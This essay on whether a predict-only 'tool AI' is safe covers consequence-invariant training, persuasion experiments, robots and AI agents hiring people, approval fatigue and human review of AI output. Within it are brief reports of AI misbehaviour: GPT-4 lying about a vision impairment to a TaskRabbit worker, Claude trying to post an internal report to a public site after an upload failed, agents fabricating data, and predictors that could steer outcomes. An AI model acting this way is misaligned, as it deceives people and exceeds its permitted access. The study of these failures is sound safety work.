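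The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. This rules out rewarding a predictor for pleasing users or, as in the example of the newspaper's bank, for accuracy after the event. Developers also may not choose among saved versions of a predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out. Even a reward for good consequences, such as saving lives, would break the rule. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can also include observations made after its release in the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

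The formal version of the requirement uses symmetries, which the paper illustrates with a random walk. A point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets the chance of each direction, within limits. A predictor could steer the point to position 5 and remain perfectly calibrated by forecasting "right" as more likely whenever the point is below 5 and "left" as more likely whenever it is above. But nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirrored forecasts at mirrored positions. If it gives a step to the right a 70 per cent chance at position 3, it must give a step to the left a 70 per cent chance at position −3. Steering towards 5 would require making "right" more likely at both positions, which the symmetry rules out.

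The same symmetry would allow steering towards zero, since a pull inwards from both sides is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out, and add that the protection is limited by how many such symmetries there are in the questions people really ask, which they do not analyse. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor along the way, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. It is hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether its training process meets this requirement.

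### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if its answers together raise the log-odds of a harmful event by more than the designers allow, even with a guardrail checking every answer before release. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) The designers name the event. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate of how much an answer would raise the log-odds of that event, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. The total increase is measured with the honest posterior, because a dangerous predictor's own estimates would be too low.

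The predictors that could result from setting a network's parameters at random can be sorted into bands by their distance from the honest posterior. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any band. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance that training produced a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

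Bengio and colleagues expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny for harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, the harm would require a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000. They accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor has to get right, such as paraphrases and contradictions of the same claim.

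The reason given for expecting a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is consequence-invariance. If nothing in training depends on the effects of answers, training can favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something it rewards. This is plausible but remains an assumption. The theorem follows in a few lines once *C*<sub>bad</sub> is finite, but whether the bound is small enough to be reassuring depends on two numbers that nobody can compute directly. Testers could refute a low estimate of *R*<sub>shell</sub> by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm the estimate.

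### Choosing between two true forecasts

The Scientist AI treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the predictor would estimate the chance that the bank fails if the newspaper announces 20 per cent, and again if it announces 95 per cent. Each estimate would match the number announced, so both are acceptable as forecasts. A separate program around the predictor, called the scaffold, then decides which to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit. It might choose 20 per cent because that forecast carries the lower risk of harm. If no announced number would match its estimate, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

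The system as a whole still steers the depositors, since it announces 20 per cent partly because they will then leave their money in the bank. This is an improvement because the choice is now made by code that people can read and dispute, rather than arising as a side effect of a reward. But it means partly giving up the premise that a tool only informs. When two forecasts would each be accurate if published but would lead to different outcomes, the system cannot simply report the facts, because the facts depend on which forecast it publishes. Publishing no forecast also has consequences, since it might alarm depositors who were used to seeing one.

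The safety case also assumes that nobody selected the data to steer the result, that the starting weights are neutral, and that the predictor learns what factual statements mean even in subjects where it has seen few direct measurements. The honest posterior must also be safe with the guardrail in place, which is not guaranteed because many answers that are acceptable one by one could add up to serious harm. The predictor might also hold knowledge that it cannot put into words, a problem the paper describes as only partly solved. The paper specifies what the program that sorts the data must achieve but does not supply one.

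LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) leaves three dangers outside the case: deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents that developers build on top of the predictor. A correct answer to a poisoner's question would not count as a failure, nor would missing a danger that did not show in the data. The exclusion of agents may be the most important, because LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. Even complete success would support the first premise only for the predictor, not for whatever people connect to it.

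### How far text moves people

An answer chosen for its effect on the reader is a serious danger only if text can strongly influence people. Experiments have measured this influence on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

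The average version tested in the study moved opinions by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 41 and 52 per cent further, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Because the researchers assigned participants to conversations at random, the text itself must have caused the difference.

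One part of the experiment comes close to the process Yudkowsky worried about. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points to the effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of methods, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

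The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims, and telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore do not seem to explain the persuasion. Accuracy alone may not prevent steering, since an almost perfectly accurate tool could presumably change people's views a great deal with true statements if something selected those statements to persuade.

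Requiring a model to be accurate makes it less able to persuade people of a false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. Models that were free to lie could raise or lower belief in the theory, but an instruction to use only accurate information made them much less able to promote it. The same instruction would protect readers less on a policy question, which usually has true facts on both sides.

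Text can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on behaviour and on attitudes were uncorrelated, so a conversation that barely changes someone's opinion may still change what they do.

The effects are much smaller when people have not come to discuss the subject. In a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly promoted a position on universal basic income for eight weeks, with little effect on participants' views. In a companion experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the covert persuasion had. Hackenburg and colleagues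 had already doubted that people would sit through long, dense political arguments outside a survey. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that the strong effects in experiments had carried over to the real world.

Someone who consults a tool is in some ways more like a participant in the open conversation than in the covert one, because they chose the question and are paying attention to the answer. But in all these experiments the researchers told the models what to argue for. The results measure how far text can sway readers when someone has decided to sway them, but not how often a system would do so without being told.

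## Which effects in the world still need people

The argument's second premise is that a tool's answers change the world only when people act on them, as when an AI persuades somebody to sign a petition. Whether this is true depends on the kind of effect, because some effects require people to do physical work and others require only an internet connection.

People can contribute judgement, as defined above, or only labour. Labour is the movement, skill or presence that brings about an effect, and a machine that did the same work would serve equally well. The courier with the sealed box supplies labour and almost no judgement. An AI can therefore depend on people for labour without depending on their judgement.

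### Code, messages and purchases

The premise that tool AI needs people to affect the world is weakest for acts that software can perform. A script, an email and a payment order are all data, so a single command can run or send them. An AI that has written an email needs only access to a mail account to send it. People still have to open the account or supply the bank card, but they can do this once and leave the later steps to the system, as users of consumer agents already do.

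*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI agents with 48 professionals on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. The agents worked at least 88 per cent faster and cost over 90 per cent less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. Professionals who fitted AI into their usual way of working became 24 per cent faster, while those who used it to automate their work became 18 per cent slower, largely because they had to check and debug what it produced.

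None of these tasks required a person to carry them out. People were useful because the agents made mistakes. The agents date from 2025, so current ones probably need less checking, and a near-perfect tool would need almost none.

### Cars and factory robots

Cars can now drive without a human driver, though physical work used to be the clearest example of an effect that needs people. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state figures showing that Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Passengers choose where to go, but no driver decides on each turn, and the cars travel nearly half their miles without a passenger.

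Self-driving cars still need people for much of the work besides driving. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seats. The cars also have trouble with surprises. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles in 15 American cities that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for.

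Factory robots do narrower jobs. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives figures from two manufacturers. Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, reports that its machines correctly separate pieces of one type of fabric for one type of product 97 per cent of the time. At an electronics company, a PIABOT robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. On another production line, the same model tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker.

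If a garment had 20 pieces and the robot separated each one with an independent 97 per cent chance of success, it would finish the whole garment without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time (0.97<sup>20</sup>). A person would have to correct mistakes on nearly half of the garments. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said that humanoid robots can perform individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people. He compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms if the grip is too strong and slips if it is too weak. A robot trained on one material may also struggle with another.

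The companies expect to extend these jobs gradually. Lou thinks robots will be proven in single processes until 2028, and factories will then start to combine them on a larger scale. In warehouses, the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

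### Automated laboratories

Experimenting requires doing physical work and deciding what to try next. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have built a system that does much of both. They added language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve, and gave the system the genome of brewer's yeast, details of the yeast's metabolism and earlier studies. Wik (2026) writes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system identifies a question, recommends an experiment, evaluates the result and revises its understanding.

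Ross King, the study's senior author, says human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. He and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to support scientists "for now" by taking over routine cycles of hypothesis and test.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night to find new materials, and each result feeds the next experiment. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and alert a graduate student, who logs in from bed and uses the cameras to look for a fix. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it without a person's help.

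A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials autonomously. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. Although robots had made the samples, it took outside researchers to show that the lab might have misidentified them.

Checking is especially hard in medicine. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts it with mathematics, where a program can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and check each at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik describes the loop between hypothesis and experiment as still often anecdotal, and proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI tracks how each result affects each hypothesis. AI already does some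 of the record-keeping. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an autonomous laboratory, says the "really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry that the model had written.

### Novices with and without AI

The best evidence for the second premise comes from people without robots. A correct answer still has to be carried out, and the person who receives it may not be able to do that.

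*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory on five biology tasks, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

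Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of 2.6 times. The AI group got further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

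AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain on computer tasks does not carry over to the laboratory.

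Some of the novices' trouble came from the models' frequent mistakes on one of the core tasks, which a near-perfect tool would not have made. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things as well as read about them. They partly lacked manual skill, which a trained technician has and, for some experiments, a robot now has too. The trial therefore supports the claim that carrying out an answer takes a skilled person or machine. It gives no reason to think that a person must do it, or that the person must judge whether the work is worth doing.

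### People who work for AI systems

An AI can also hire people to do what it can't do itself. In 2023, OpenAI reported an early example from a safety test of its model GPT-4. With some help from the testers, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker, who had no way to check this, solved the puzzle.

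Websites now offer this kind of help. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people, post jobs and arrange payment through software, and advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected 303 listings from the site that month, with a median pay of $25 per worker. Ninety-nine of the listings came through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, and the site labeled nearly all the posters as human.

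RentAHuman is evidence that an AI can hire people, but later evidence suggests that AI systems are still a minority of the employers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May. Labels attributed 676 of them to humans and 72 to agents or bots, though nobody had verified the labels. The 72 came from only 20 account names, and more than half of all the listings had already been cancelled. In October, the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. One of these people, a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 to hold a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job" in a Budapest square for two hours.

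It also shows how little judgement such work may require. One listing offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did this without learning what it was for. As with the courier, that person's refusal would probably have changed little, since the typical listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applications.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that by hiring people, an AI agent gains every physical ability they have, including driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. If so, an AI can act physically long before robots are good enough, as long as it has money and people want the work. This would technically satisfy the second premise without giving people control of the plan.

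### The Human Tool experiment

An AI can also organise the work of the person it is meant to serve. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that treats its user as one of the tools it can call, alongside ordinary software. It keeps a profile of the person's abilities, knowledge and authority to make decisions. The AI breaks a task into parts, does most of them itself, and turns to the person when a part requires one of these.

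The researchers tested this with 32 participants. Half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each participant had 15 minutes for each of two similar tasks, one with the Human Tool system and one with a standard assistant that waited for the user to direct it. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out the effects of practice.

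Travel planners and story writers both did better when the AI was in charge. Travel plans scored 86.7 per cent for accuracy, compared with 72.7 per cent with the standard assistant. Story outlines marked by a language model scored 68.4, compared with 58.6, and human raters also preferred the outlines made with the AI in charge. Story writers reported about 20 per cent less mental effort, but the reduction for travel planners was too uncertain to count as a finding. The system mostly called on people to make choices or give their preferences.

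This is a small study of two low-stakes tasks, and the paper reports only its statistically significant results. The study also used an old model, although a stronger one would presumably need less help with organising. Some participants said they felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, which may be a mild form of losing control.

Tang and colleagues maintain that people in such a system are still "the ultimate locus of value", because its success depends on whether they find the result useful and satisfying. This was plausible in their experiment, because the person the AI called on was also the person it was trying to please. When an AI hires a stranger, those are different people. The walker in Porto was a tool in much the same sense, but nobody designed the task for the walker's benefit. Being useful to a system does not make people its purpose unless somebody builds it to serve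 them.

### Signing and owning

Some acts need people because of the law. Software cannot own a house or be sued, so an AI agent that buys something or hires somebody has to do so on behalf of a person or an organisation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, might treat both the user and the AI as agents who pass tasks down a chain.

But the law often requires a named person to be responsible for a decision without requiring that person to make it. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to form contracts that bind their users even if nobody has looked at the terms. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter because it restricts decisions that involve no human, though the SCHUFA case showed how small the human role can be in practice.

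Others can also pay to use a person's standing. In YeckehZaare's sample, 24 per cent of the listings required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. For jobs like these, the requester may need the worker's identity more than their labour.

### Cost, law and what people want

Most of the remaining dependence on human labour is a matter of cost. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, so buying one makes sense for a job that repeats all day. For a one-off errand, it is cheaper to pay somebody nearby $25. People could remain cheaper for such errands for many years, but their advantage will shrink as robots learn to handle unfamiliar objects. Much of the need for human judgement will also shrink as AI systems make fewer mistakes, because people check code and laboratory results to catch those mistakes.

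A legal requirement to involve people can survive even when machines do the work better and more cheaply, which makes it a sturdier basis for human control than cost. But it keeps people in charge only where it requires a person to decide, and lawmakers can relax it, as the proposed changes to Article 22 show.

People will still be needed where the act has to be theirs. An AI might predict perfectly that a patient would agree to an operation, but the prediction is not the patient's consent. People are also the final authority on what they want, so they are the standard for judging any guess about their wishes. This second kind of dependence does not support the premise that tool AI needs people to affect the world, because it concerns whether a result is good for people, and a bad result can still happen without their help. For example, an AI with a bank card can book a holiday even if nobody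 wants it.

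## Whether people judge an answer before they act on it

Many answers still affect the world only through a person's actions, and the argument's third premise is that this person judges an answer before acting on it. By the test given earlier, they judge it only if a bad answer would have changed their opinion and their opinion would have changed the outcome. Researchers can apply this test by planting a bad answer and recording what people do with it. Theorists had reasons to expect people to do poorly long before anyone tried this with language models.

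### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. But automation also removes the practice that made the operator good at these tasks.

An operator who has only been watching loses the fine timing of manual control, and may make the plant swing above and below its target when he takes over. He will probably have to take over when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. His knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Operators of manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that.

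Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

One of Bainbridge's cases resembles a near-perfect tool. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. He can only ask whether they seem acceptable, and if his judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how he could know which ones to reject. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way an impossible task. She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

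Mitchell and colleagues apply the same irony to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They use the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that repeated permission requests cause. They also argue that users lose track of what the agent is doing, and that users' skills fade as they hand over the work.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without new experiments, and the evidence they cite is uneven. On losing track, they rely mainly on research into older kinds of automation, some of it from the 1990s. On fading skill, they cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and "initial evidence" of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of what they report about tedium comes from users' own accounts. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on user approvals,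 and the quick approvals of tired users teach the agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim. They cite no measurement of this loop.

### What users approve

Approval fatigue is the easiest of these effects to measure, because software can record every click. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

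A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, just as frequent refusals did not prove that the banks were careless in the SCHUFA case. To tell whether users are careless, someone has to observe what they do with a dangerous command.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

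People blocked only six dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Still, a fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is what approval fatigue would produce. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automatic check itself missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and said that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

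Users are much more critical of the plans Claude Code shows them, and reject 39 per cent. A plan concerns what the user wants done, and the user knows more about that than the agent does. Many of these rejections are presumably requests for changes, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Unlike paid testers, who lose nothing by approving a bad command, doctors have strong reasons to catch a wrong diagnosis. They still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

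*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

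The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

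Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

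In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a near-perfect tool's would be. Half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors were wrong, as were 30 per cent of the later suggestions given to the radiologists. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rare, but neither experiment tested this.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

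Human review can also lead to a worse decision than the model's answer alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model while the others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

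This pattern was common in the early research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

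Overall, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

In one group of experiments in the analysis, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people managed 55 per cent, and the two together reached 69. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, users of a near-perfect tool would have trouble judging its answers, because they would be worse than the tool on most questions.

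*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more hopeful analysis of the same studies. The typical experiment gave people about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3), though the uncertainty was large. When people received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

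None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues make a fair case that the pessimistic average partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments. But their remedy would work less well with a near-perfect tool. If one answer in 200 is wrong, someone who works through 30 tasks will probably see no errors and learn only that the tool is reliable.

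Computer-assisted chess shows how the human share of the work can shrink over the years. In "advanced chess", each player is a person working with a chess program. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to programs but won games by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

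The essay gives no match statistics for this history, but the sequence fits Vaccaro and colleagues' result. Human judgement improved the play while people were still better than the programs at something, and introduced errors once they were not. The parallel with other uses of AI is imperfect, because everyone at a chessboard agrees on what counts as winning, so a program that finds better moves leaves its partner little to add. If a program found better ways to spend a city's budget, people would still have to decide what the budget is for.

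### Handing over personal decisions

People sometimes leave even that kind of decision to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

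Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner or prospect, and Claude wrote complete messages, emojis included, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seemed to send these messages with little or no change. Some later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

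Many of these users apparently acted on an answer without judging it. The study can't show how many, because its data include only the conversations, and somebody who copies a message word for word may have read it carefully and agreed with it. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind than to conversations in general. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reward it for taking decisions away from people, which gives some support to the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. These conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

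People can defer to an AI without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that somebody who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars but remain just as able to live by their own values. Accepting an answer unchecked can be sensible if the answer is very likely to be right and little depends on it.

### When review pays

The cost of checking and the cost of errors together decide when it makes sense to review an answer. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, while *d* is again the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches. Reviewing an answer then avoids an average loss of *pdL*. But reviewers also reject some good answers. Let *f* be the share of good answers they reject, *G* the value of a good answer, and *c* the cost of the review itself. Review pays if

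*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fG* + *c*

The formula assumes that a rejected answer brings neither gain nor loss. The table uses illustrative numbers, with *f* = 0.1, *G* = 10 and *c* = 1 throughout.

| Wrong answers (*p*) | Loss per error (*L*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 60% | 3.0 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 100 | 60% | 0.3 | 2.0 | No |
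| 0.1% | 10,000 | 60% | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | No |

If each error causes a loss of 100 and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, a review that costs 2 is worthwhile only when at least about 3.3 per cent of answers are wrong. Routine review therefore becomes wasteful once a tool is accurate enough, and people who stop checking it may be acting reasonably. If an error would be a disaster, review of the same quality is still worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

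The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught after 50 requests. At that level, the time spent on review outweighs the loss avoided, even when an error would be disastrous. *p* and *d* are separate numbers in the formula, but they are probably linked. If reviewers become less alert as errors become rarer, improving a tool lowers both.

The obvious approach is to review only high-stakes answers, which also keeps the number of reviews small enough for people to stay alert. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. An error would cost 10,000 in ten of them and 100 in the rest. If each review costs 2 and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, checking only those ten answers brings an average net gain of 40, while checking all 1,000 brings an average net loss of about 1,880.

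This works only if people can tell which ten answers matter. Sometimes they can, since most people would double-check a command that deletes a database, and Anthropic still advises users to review changes to important live systems themselves. Other dangers start in routine work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, a task nobody would have picked out as risky. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the automatic check stopped it.

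### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine can check some answers with almost no chance of error. In the formula, *d* is then close to one and *f* is close to zero, and the review may take very little time or effort.

The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

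The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
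- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

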